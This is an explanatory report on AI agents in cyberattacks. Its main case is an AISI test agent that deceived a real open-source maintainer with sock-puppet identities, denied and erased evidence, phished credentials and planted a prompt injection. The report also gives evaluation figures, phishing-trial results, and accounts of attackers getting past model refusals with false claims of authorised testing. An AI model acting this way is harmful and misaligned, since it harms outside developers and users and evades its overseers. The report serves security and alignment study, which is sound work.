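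## An agent tries to deceive a software maintainer, July 2026

In late July 2026, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an existing open-source project. Unlike the Mythos 5 agent that published a malicious package on PyPI, this one needed the approval of the maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into the program. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the agent spent 34 hours trying to get its code accepted.

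The agent was in a test run by AISI, the British institute that built The Last Ones. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the test compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. Each agent had to complete a capture-the-flag exercise on a simulated network. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers and deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, by contrast, nobody had intended to give the agents open internet access.

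### Two coincidences and a stranger's project

The agent chose its target by mistake. It searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found a developer's GitHub project whose name matched a theme word from the simulated network. The project led it to a second developer, whose email domain also appeared in the network's record of addresses its machines had looked up. Neither developer was connected to AISI. But the agent concluded that if it hid malicious code in one developer's software, a machine inside the simulated network would install the next update and give it a way in.

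The Hacker News describes this reasoning as wrong at every step. The change would still have compromised other people working on the project, and anyone who later downloaded the program's installer, if the maintainer had accepted it.

The agent hid the malicious code in a change that also fixed a real bug. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was harmful, the agent denied it and removed the evidence from the change's history. It then used a second invented identity, supposedly a user of the program, to say that the code was fine, and used the first identity to thank the second for checking. In all, it tried three versions of the malicious code, replacing each of the first two after someone objected.

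The agent also wrote to the two developers directly. It sent them files five times under invented names, twice with malicious code and three times with messages urging them to accept the change. Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that the agent signed one bug report in Danish to seem more convincing to a Danish-speaking maintainer. It used some of the messages to try to steal a developer's GitHub credentials, which would have let it approve the change itself.

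The agent also targeted developers' AI coding assistants. It planted a prompt injection in a bug report that these assistants might read. A prompt injection is text that an attacker writes so that a language model will treat it as an instruction.

### A student's warning

AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the malicious code. But according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which draws on Reuters reporting, a bystander noticed it first. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer and later found the prompt injection. He did not realise he was arguing with an AI agent, and he began to doubt his conclusion when two accounts disagreed with him. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help examine it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer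 closed the request.

Human code review worked here even though the attacker was persistent and wrote convincingly. Reviewers can also reject harmful code without knowing who or what wrote it. But many open-source projects depend on one or two volunteers with little time, and a change that fixes a real bug and has another user's support looks worth accepting. Demir's doubts suggest that the second identity had some effect on a reader who was already suspicious. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. An agent could also offer changes to hundreds of projects and succeed if just one reviewer was careless.

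Projects can make review less dependent on one alert person by requiring a second trusted developer to approve changes from strangers, running unfamiliar code in isolation first, and ignoring endorsements from accounts with no history. None of this would stop a prompt injection from reaching a coding assistant, so the assistant also needs limits on what it can do without asking its user.

Anthropic describes an earlier case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected an agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him to reverse the decision. The July incident went further because the agent invented people to deceive the maintainer. AISI said it had never before seen such severe unprompted deception of a real person.

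### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the limits of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, both in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions came from the one Mythos 5 agent that was trying to get its code accepted, and each new step in that effort could add to the count. Dividing the actions by the number of runs would therefore be a poor measure of how often an agent starts such an attack.

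Counting runs gives 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these percentages are not much better for comparing the models. The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages that offered to work with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a Mythos 5 agent posted its own GitHub credentials for the others. AISI also has not shown that it tested the two models under the same conditions.

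The actions also varied in seriousness. In four runs, Mythos 5 agents made attack tools on their test machines reachable from the public internet, and GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar. It opened accounts with six internet services, solving four of the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. It then put a malicious server online to attack the simulated network, but a mistake in the server's settings made the attack fail. Its other action was to break into a GitHub account that another AI agent had created.

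### A hard task with incomplete limits

AISI says the agents acted this way to solve the challenge. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the permitted targets. The mistake cannot be the whole explanation, since some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

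OpenAI says the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. But the instructions did not specify what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet. AISI had previously thought it unnecessary to specify this for models with safety training.

The programmer Simon Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising", given the open connection and the missing classifiers. Those choices made the attacks possible, and AISI accepts part of the blame. But the same choices don't explain why agents stayed within the limits in 112 of the 122 runs. People set the challenge, but they did not choose the developers as targets or suggest deceiving them.

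Nobody was watching the agents as they worked. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff contained the incident within about an hour, but the agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July. AISI is now adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

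### Did the agent think the maintainer was real?

In August, AISI could not say when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. The agent had written in its reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

AISI's researchers later tested whether the agent would have behaved differently with better information (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change and removed misleading descriptions of real people as simulated. They added up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, or that the agent was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue, with another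 model simulating outside replies, or asked it about the maintainer.

With about four statements added to the summary, Mythos 5 wrote more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16 added, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, by preparing or attempting a harmful step. When the summary also contained an explicit order not to attack, the model continued in three of 25 runs.

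A simple mistake about who was real is therefore a poor explanation of what Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model favoured conclusions that let it finish its task. When they asked the model whether the maintainer was real, its most common bad argument was that his project contained a file of instructions for Claude, which it took for bait, although many human developers keep such a file. It also argued that a proper exercise would never allow an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer had to be fictional. The researchers found 15 kinds of bad argument across the models, all supporting the idea that the maintainer was simulated.

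Other models behaved in similar ways, though usually less often. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that in Anthropic's own replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Both sets of experiments start from a record in which the agent had already found its target, so they are better evidence of how hard the agent was to stop than of how often it would choose such a target. METR is due to review the incident independently, and AISI is giving METR the transcripts.

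### Supply-chain attacks in simulation

To find out whether the behaviour was more general, AISI built a test in which models could attack only simulated people. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports the test's first use, on OpenAI's model before release. In each of the current version's 100 scenarios, the agent gets a hacking challenge with a stated target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 runs the simulation. The researchers record how far the agent goes against an outsider, from investigating a project to creating a fake identity to trying to deliver malicious code.

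The Next Web reported in September that Astra carried out a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked either model to do so. In October, Järviniemi and colleagues published slightly higher figures for both, along with results for six other models. They also examined the models' reasoning to see why agents sometimes held back from completing the attack.

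| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | outside the task or harmful |
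| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 got the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might well carry out the attack.

These percentages measure attempts and can't show how often the deception would succeed, because no real maintainer had to decide whether to trust the agent. They also don't show how often the models would attack outsiders in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the classifiers and designed the scenarios to resemble the July incident. The rates could also be too low, since some agents ran out of time early, often while trying to create a fake identity.

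Many models also suspected that part of the setup was artificial. Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet, but its attacks still went beyond its instructions. The newer Claude models instead suspected that the exercise was a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, and its successors did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the fall from 60% to almost nothing is due to better behaviour and how much is due to models recognising the test.

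## Phishing trials: how often people fall for messages written by AI

AISI could count how often a model tried to deceive a simulated maintainer, but measuring how often deception works requires real people. Researchers do this with phishing trials, sending deceptive but harmless messages to volunteers or to employees whose organisation is testing them. Each message contains a link unique to its recipient, so a server can record who clicked. The linked page usually explains the test or asks why the person clicked.

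People who expect phishing look out for it, so researchers often get an ethics board's permission to describe a study vaguely at first and explain it fully afterwards. Other researchers only ask people to judge messages. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared participants' ratings of AI-written and real phishing emails, because sending targeted attacks raises serious ethical concerns. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asked people whether they would open a link. Such surveys can show which details make a message believable, but people may behave differently when they have a full inbox and a deadline.

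### Opening, clicking and typing a password

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of how often people opened phishing test emails, clicked on them and entered credentials. An American university sent 192,840 of these emails to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020, before AI-written phishing was a concern. Staff opened 35% of the emails, clicked on 12% and entered credentials in response to 3%. The university tracked opening and credentials in only some campaigns, so the three percentages don't all cover the same emails, but entering credentials was clearly much rarer than clicking. The records don't cover account loss, which doesn't always follow when someone enters credentials.

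Most trials of AI-written phishing messages measure only whether people click a link. A click alone can cause harm if the page exploits a flaw in the browser, but usually the attacker still needs the visitor to enter information, approve a request or run a file. The click rate is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of accounts lost than to an estimate of it.

### The 2024 trial

The best-known trial tested spear phishing, which targets a particular person. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and randomly divided them into four groups of about 25.

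The first group received a generic phishing email, and 12% clicked. The second received an email written by human experts, and 54% clicked. For the third, an AI system searched the web for information about each person, then wrote and sent a personalized email without human help. Again, 54% clicked. In the fourth group, where the researchers could correct the AI system's work, 56% clicked.

The AI-written emails clearly did better than the generic one, but it is much less certain that they matched the experts' email. With so few participants, the true click rate for the automated emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI system wrote a different one for each person. An expert who researched every recipient might have done better, though at much greater cost.

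Participants had stated their university and field when they signed up, which made them easier for the AI system to find online. The system gathered accurate and useful information about 88% of them and picked the wrong person in 4% of cases.

The strongest argument for taking AI phishing seriously is its low cost. Researching one person and writing them an email by hand took about 34 minutes, whereas the automated system cost about four cents per email. Heiding and colleagues calculated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. But they found no credible figure for how often a click earns the attacker money, so they used rates from legitimate marketing. Depending on the rate, an attacker would need between about 2,900 and 54,000 targets to recover the cost of building the system.

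### Older volunteers and office workers

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on at least one. Heiding and Lermen call them "compromised", although the trial didn't take their passwords or money. The trial had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI made the messages more effective.

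The emails sent to older people came from shared templates instead of research into each person, and some volunteers received three within a few days, which may have made them suspicious. The fall from 54% to 11% therefore doesn't show that older people are harder to fool. One of those who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, had recently fallen for a real scam but lost no money because the bank declined the payment.

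Heiding and Lermen also asked six models to write phishing emails. Four complied at least 70% of the time with at least one version of the request, so a criminal refused by one model could try another.

Evidence from workplaces is more limited. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared AI-written and human-written messages in a large organisation. In lateral phishing, the message appears to come from inside the recipient's own organisation. A later review, *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), describes what appears to be the same study and reports that the AI-written emails worked as well as those by communications professionals. In both this study and the 2024 trial, the AI system matched skilled people but did not clearly beat them.

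### Voices and long conversations

Attackers usually contact help desks and bank customers by phone instead of email. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested ViKing, an AI system that makes voice phishing ("vishing") calls. The researchers gave volunteers invented personal data to protect and didn't tell them that the callers were AI systems. Each successive group received stronger warnings about revealing sensitive data to strangers. People probably guard invented data less carefully than their own savings, so the trial may overstate how much a real caller would obtain.

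In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners couldn't reliably distinguish AI-generated scam calls from human recordings, and mistook each for the other. They took hesitations and breathing as signs of a person, although AI systems can now imitate both, and some judged monotonous human speakers to be machines. Listening for a robotic voice is therefore a poor defence. These results don't show how well a cloned voice would fool a relative or colleague who knows the real one.

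In *ScamAgents* (2025), people rated 50 AI-written scam dialogues as slightly less persuasive than 50 transcripts of real scam calls, with average scores of 3.6 and 3.9.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), the longest trial of live deception, studied the part of a romance scam in which the scammer builds trust. Participants exchanged text messages with two partners for a week, unaware that one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished, 46% did so for the AI partner and 18% for the human.

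That is about ten people against four. The human partners were also novices with six hours' training, and they recommended a different kind of app. The result shows that an agent could keep up a false identity for a week and then get a stranger to install software, but it can't show that an agent would outdo an experienced scammer. Participants sent the AI partner 70% to 80% of all their messages, and several praised it as a good listener. Three commercial or freely available content filters detected none of the AI-led conversations, probably because friendly messages look harmless until the final request.

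### Persuading people to give money

Much larger experiments have compared AI with expert persuaders, though they did not involve fraud. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In one experiment, AI systems changed people's opinions on political questions 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. The debaters had researched the questions in advance and could win up to £1,000.

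The donation experiment is closer to fraud because it involved real money. Each participant chatted with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. The fundraisers raised average donations by about 7 pence and Claude raised them by about 21 pence, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been the amount they could write. In the political conversations, they answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and length, the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. An AI caller would probably lose much of this advantage on the phone, because it would have to speak slowly enough for the listener to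 follow. But an attacker doesn't need to be more persuasive than human experts, because human callers already persuade help desks to reset passwords.

Other findings apply more directly to fraud. Participants were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of its claims were false. Most of the change in opinion faded within months, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months. This fading would matter to a charity seeking regular donors, but less to a thief, who needs the victim to stay convinced only until the payment goes through.

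Fraud is also harder than asking for these donations. The donation request was open and for a real charity, so the AI system didn't have to invent an employer or explain why a payment was secret. Participants had agreed to talk to a stranger and had only £1 at stake. A worker who receives an odd request can check it with a colleague. An agent must also reach the worker first, which can take a long time, as it did for the Mythos 5 agent that needed a phone number.

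### What phishing achieves without AI

Mass phishing worked before language models could write it. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed 19,789 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation through eight months of phishing tests in 2023. Although the messages weren't personalised, 31% of recipients clicked on the most effective one, and 2% clicked on the least effective. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth.

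Generic messages can therefore do far better than the 12% in the 2024 trial, so AI's advantage may be smaller elsewhere than it was there. Patience also helped the testers a great deal. If AI mainly makes good messages cheaper to produce, criminals who already send millions of messages may gain less than those who want to target a few hundred people individually.

Training makes only a small difference, so an organisation can't rely on it alone for protection from better-written messages. Ho and colleagues randomly assigned employees to different kinds of training or none, and the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average. More than half of the training sessions that followed a click ended within ten seconds. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) had already found that voluntary training after a click didn't improve later detection. Hydari and colleagues found that people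 who clicked once were more likely to click next time, mostly because of lasting differences between employees.

Mail filters are a stronger defence, but workplace trials normally switch them off for the test messages. In two months of the healthcare trial, staff set up this exception incorrectly for one group, and Microsoft's filter quarantined nearly all that group's emails. Heiding and colleagues also had to rewrite their generic spam message until it got through, because many email programs blocked the original. Published click rates therefore apply to messages that have already reached the inbox.

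AI weakens filters that look for known text, because it can write a new message for every recipient. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, adds that these messages contain fewer of the language errors that can reveal phishing. But filters also judge the sender, and good writing doesn't give a new web domain a good reputation. Attackers can keep buying new domains, which Heiding and colleagues estimate costs about one cent per email. Sender reputation therefore limits small, careful campaigns less than large ones.

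Language models can also help detect phishing. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to show that the model would raise few enough false alarms for office use. A filter that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten would still have a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18.

### What a typed password is worth

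Suppose phishing emails reach 50 employees of the furniture wholesaler and each employee has a 5% chance of entering a password. The chance that nobody does is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one person does is about 92%. If a filter stopped 45 of the 50 emails, the chance that at least one person enters a password would fall to about 23%.

This calculation assumes that employees decide independently. In practice, they may all find the same message convincing or absurd. If the message had a 50% chance of fooling 10% of employees and a 50% chance of fooling nobody, the average would still be 5%, but the chance of getting at least one password would be only about 50%. An early report to the security team could reduce that chance further.

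Whether the attacker then gets into an account depends on the login. The table uses invented rates to show how much the login matters when all 50 emails arrive.

| Login and attack | Share of employees who make the necessary mistake | Chance of at least one lost account |
|---|---|---|
| Password alone | 5% enter it | 92% |
| Password and a code, relayed by a fake site | 2.5% enter both | 72% |
| Passkey only, with a fake site | not applicable | 0% by this method |
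| Passkey only, with malware that copies session cookies | 1% run the malware | 39% |

A stolen password can still work at that service if the company accepts passwords there alongside passkeys. The employee may also have reused the password elsewhere.

An attacker who steals a login session doesn't need the password. The important figure is therefore the share of employees who run the session-stealing malware, which a trial of fake login pages doesn't measure. Changing the password afterwards may not remove the intruder unless the company also ends every open session.

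A help-desk reset can undo a passkey's protection even if none of the 50 employees makes a mistake. The attacker has to deceive only the person who can register a new device, and may use details from a phished mailbox to sound genuine. If each call had a 10% chance of working and nobody connected the failed attempts, an attacker who made ten calls would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Calling the employee back would stop most such attempts, even by persuasive callers.

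## Campaigns in which people direct agents

In the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents, agents attacked outsiders although nobody had told them to. Criminals and spies tell agents to attack, and can also supply things that an agent working alone often lacks, such as a phone number, a list of targets or a second opinion on a doubtful result. Four campaigns that came to light between November 2025 and October 2026 left enough evidence to roughly separate the person's work from the agent's.

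### A spying campaign with a few human decisions

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to try to break into technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group labelled GTG-1002. The group had roughly 30 targets, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means no more than five, the confirmed success rate was at most about one in six.

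The operators had built a program that divided each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and handed them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked like routine technical work when seen alone. People chose the targets and approved each move to the next stage.

| Stage | What the agent did | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Found a flaw, wrote and tested an exploit, entered the network and explored it (1 to 4 hours) | Read the findings and approved the attack (2 to 10 minutes) |
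| Moving further | Collected credentials and tested which systems accepted them | Reviewed the credentials and approved access to the most sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched a database, created an account for later visits and sorted the data by value (2 to 6 hours) | Approved what to take (5 to 20 minutes) |

In the first example, the agent got in through a server-side request forgery flaw and then relied mainly on credentials. The group used free tools that professional security testers also use and wrote hardly any malware. Its main technical achievement was the program that coordinated the agents, and a beginner would have struggled to build that in 2025.

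In the two examples that give times, the person accounted for about 1% to 14% of the working time. Across the whole campaign, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work independently. The company doesn't explain how it measured this, and "tactical" work excludes choosing targets. Time spent deciding whether to attack a government agency also matters more than the same amount of time spent scanning. The estimate is good evidence that the operators saved a lot of labour, but weaker evidence that the agent could have run the campaign without them.

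The operators also had to check the agent's work. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. An exaggerated claim about a stolen document wastes more of an attacker's time than an invented password, which fails at login, because only someone who knows the subject can tell whether the document is valuable. Anthropic considers this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

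The campaign ended because Anthropic could see what its customers were doing. It detected the attack while it was under way, and over the next ten days it banned the group's accounts and warned the organisations affected. Nobody could have done the same if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines.

### Complaints about the evidence

Critics objected that outsiders could check very little of this account. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the internet addresses or file fingerprints that security companies usually release so that others can search their records for the same intruder. Some critics also wondered why Chinese state hackers would choose an American company's closely monitored model when they could use Chinese ones. Critics also faulted Anthropic for suggesting that attackers probably use other companies' models in the same way, because the company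 sees only how people use Claude.

Anthropic's claims about speed were also inconsistent. CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks* quotes a statement that the AI made "thousands of requests per second". The full report describes thousands of requests at a rate of several operations per second, which is perhaps a thousand times slower. Anthropic argues that even this pace proves that the model acted autonomously. But ordinary scanning programs without a language model also send many requests per second, so the pace proves only that the attack was automated.

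The report doesn't reproduce Anthropic's records of what the operators typed and what Claude did next, which would be much stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the following September, addressed one of the complaints by listing technical traces for several newer campaigns. Researchers outside the company have since described campaigns with a similar division of work, which makes the original account more believable but doesn't confirm its details.

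### How Sysdig inferred that an agent was at work

When the security company Sysdig recorded an intrusion on 10 May 2026, it could see the commands that reached the attacked machines but not the instructions behind them. Using only those commands, Clark (2026) argues in *AI agent at the wheel* that a language model was choosing them.

The intruder got in through a known vulnerability in marimo, a notebook program that lets people write and run code through a web browser. The flaw let a stranger get a command line on an unpatched copy with a single connection. About 30 seconds after connecting, the intruder was searching the machine for credentials, and it found two for the owner's cloud account. It used these to open a store of secrets, which held the key to a gateway machine for the internal network. It then used a password file on the gateway to get into a database and copied the contents.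 The intrusion needed one software flaw and several credentials, but it did not require deceiving anyone.

Clark says this took less than an hour, but his timeline covers about 69 minutes. It lists no activity for 48 of those minutes, between the end of the notebook session and the first use of the stolen cloud credentials. A person could have been reading the results or deciding what to do next during that gap. Clark's case for an agent rests on the work on the gateway and the database, which took only 113 seconds.

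Part of Clark's case is that the intruder seemed to improvise. It requested six tables from the database by name, although nothing on the gateway identified the application that used the database. Most of the names fit a popular tool for building AI workflows, but one did not exist in that tool. Clark concludes that a model was guessing from general knowledge. But the intruder had requested a list of the database's tables eight seconds before copying the first one, so it may have read the names rather than guessed them.

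The other signs are stronger. The commands included a comment in Chinese about seeing what else was possible, and there would be no reason to put such a remark in a script written in advance. The commands also put markers between results, limited their length and hid error messages, which makes the output easier for a program to read. The intruder also kept using what it had just found. For example, it took a password from a file and used it in the next database commands, and it picked one secret from a list it had received about 20 seconds earlier.

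A careful programmer could produce any one of these signs, but Clark argues that neither a script nor a person typing would produce all of them at once while connecting from six addresses and starting eight sessions in under two minutes. That makes an agent likely, though a person pasting in commands written by a chatbot might leave many of the same traces. Clark doesn't identify the model. The evidence is also little help in determining who broke into the notebook, because the theft of cloud credentials followed a pattern that Sysdig had already seen in other attacks on the same flaw.

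Installing the available fix would have kept the intruder out. The flaw was already in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, and the deadline for federal agencies to fix it had passed. The owner could also have kept powerful cloud credentials off a machine exposed to the internet. Blocking suspicious IP addresses would have helped much less, because the intruder spread 12 requests to the cloud account across 11 addresses in 22 seconds.

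Clark thinks agents reduce the work an attack takes more than they add new capabilities. A criminal with a script has to rewrite it for each unfamiliar system, whereas an agent can read an unexpected result and try something else. Defenders who look for a known sequence of commands will therefore miss more attacks. They should have more success watching for actions that reveal the intruder's goals, such as reading stored credentials or copying a whole database, because those goals change little between attacks.

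### A novice with two coding agents

The third campaign left much fuller records because the attacker was careless. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* explains that a friend of the researchers found an intruder using his server to attack other people. The intruder had installed Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, on the server. Before cleaning it, the friend copied the intruder's working folder. The folder contained more than 1,000 agent sessions, with the attacker's instructions and the models' reasoning, and documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

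*Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an attacker who often just named a target and told Claude in a few vague words to investigate it. The agent then looked for services open to the internet, identified possible flaws, wrote exploits, confirmed that it had got in, and collected data and credentials. The researchers concluded that Claude supplied much of the technical skill that the attacker seemed to lack.

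The attacker wasn't a complete beginner, since he knew how to take over other people's AI agents. He stole his copy of Claude Code from a software developer whose server he broke into on 2 February 2026. Two weeks later he copied the whole server to a machine he controlled. His folder also contained other stolen copies of Claude. But Claude had helped him break into the developer's server, so this doesn't show how much he could have done without an agent.

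The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, both at least one generation behind the best models available when OALABS published its findings. Evidently, an attacker doesn't need the newest model to enter poorly protected companies. His success rate is unknown because nobody has published how many companies he tried and failed to enter. The records contain no evidence that he made money, although the cybersecurity site HEAL Security reports that he asked Claude to help crack the password of a stolen cryptocurrency wallet.

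Captured records probably overrepresent careless attackers. Cisco Talos, the research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, collected similar records that hackers had left exposed. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that these hackers ranged widely in skill and mostly used closed commercial models. Both collections miss criminals who erase their records, some of whom may get better results from the same agents.

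### When refusals held and when false claims worked

In more than 1,000 sessions, Claude blocked the OALABS attacker nine times for breaking its usage policy, and Codex did so once. He presented his attacks as authorised security tests, and when a model blocked a request, he usually got it through by rewording it.

Most of the blocks came when the attacker asked how to make money from stolen data, which a genuine tester has no reason to do. The models were better at recognising an obviously criminal purpose than at recognising a break-in without permission. He still eventually got a list of ways to profit, including extortion and selling access to other criminals.

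The GTG-1002 operators posed as employees of security firms that were testing their clients' defences. The same false claim of authorised testing had worked earlier in 2025, when a criminal gave it to Claude Code along with instructions for choosing and attacking targets. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI coding assistant helped attacker breach, extort 17 distinct organizations* (2025) reports that he used the agent for nearly every step, including working out how much ransom each victim could pay.

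These claims are hard to reject because professional testers make them too, and carry out many of the same attacks. The difference is whether the owner has given permission, which can't be determined from the request. OALABS opposes stricter refusals, arguing that they would hinder defenders while attackers moved to less restrictive models. OALABS's researchers ran into Claude's blocks while building a program to analyse the attacker's records. Commercial models had similarly refused to help Hugging Face investigate its intruders.

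Besides refusing more requests, a developer can examine a customer's activity over time. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 this way, but only after the group had launched its campaign. A developer can also verify a tester's identity and permission before providing the most capable models. In the cyber cases Anthropic described in September 2026, attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but not Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. That is encouraging, but the cases include only misuse that Anthropic detected.

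### About $50 per break-in

The fourth campaign was much larger and required less human involvement. The attackers used Cairn, a free program that divides a problem among several agents and lets them share results on a common board. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen copies of Cairn that attackers had left open to the internet, and watched the agents work. The most active attacker was a Chinese-speaking hacker who began on 25 September 2026. Reuters reported Fagerland's findings on 19 October, and NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies* reproduces that report.

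The hacker wrote fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions, outlining the preferred methods of attack. The agents then tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, and succeeded at more than 100. Fagerland estimates the effort used about $5,000 worth of tokens.

In round numbers, the agents succeeded at 100 of 1,200 sites, or about 8%. Each attempt cost about $4.17 ($5,000 divided by 1,200), and each success cost $50. The cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, so an attacker whose agents succeed half as often pays twice as much per break-in. *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), a Russian-language account of NorForge's report, gives NorForge's figures as an average cost of about $5 per task, including failures, and a typical success rate of about 10% across the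 groups it studied. Those figures also work out to about $50 per success.

Other attackers have been less successful. Softprom's *AI-Agent Cyberattacks* summarises a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, on an agent that attacked about 460 targets after a single command. Most of its autonomous attempts failed. It was confirmed to have taken data from three devices and gained control of 11 marimo notebooks (the program involved in the Sysdig case), a success rate of about 3%. At $4.17 per attempt, each break-in would cost about $137, so the attacker would still profit by making a few hundred dollars from each victim.

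The time spent on each attack may explain part of the difference. The NorForge hacker's successful attacks took around 23 hours each. In one, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for other systems connected with the company. They found a control panel open to the public and a subtle flaw in how it handled data. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run commands on the server. Fagerland, who has worked in cybersecurity for nearly three decades, was impressed and said he had assumed such agents would need at least some supervision.

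A hundred successes at 23 hours each come to 2,300 hours. A person working at the agents' pace for eight hours a day would need about 290 working days. The hacker's agents took around three weeks because they ran many attacks at once. A skilled human intruder might be much faster on a single site, but could not have worked on hundreds of sites in parallel for the price of the tokens.

The $5,000 estimate leaves out servers, the hacker's own time and any later work to make money from the access. An attacker can also pay nothing for tokens. Anthropic describes a political activist who ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on access keys stolen from its customers. Those customers paid for the attacks and appeared to be responsible for them.

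### Whose model was it?

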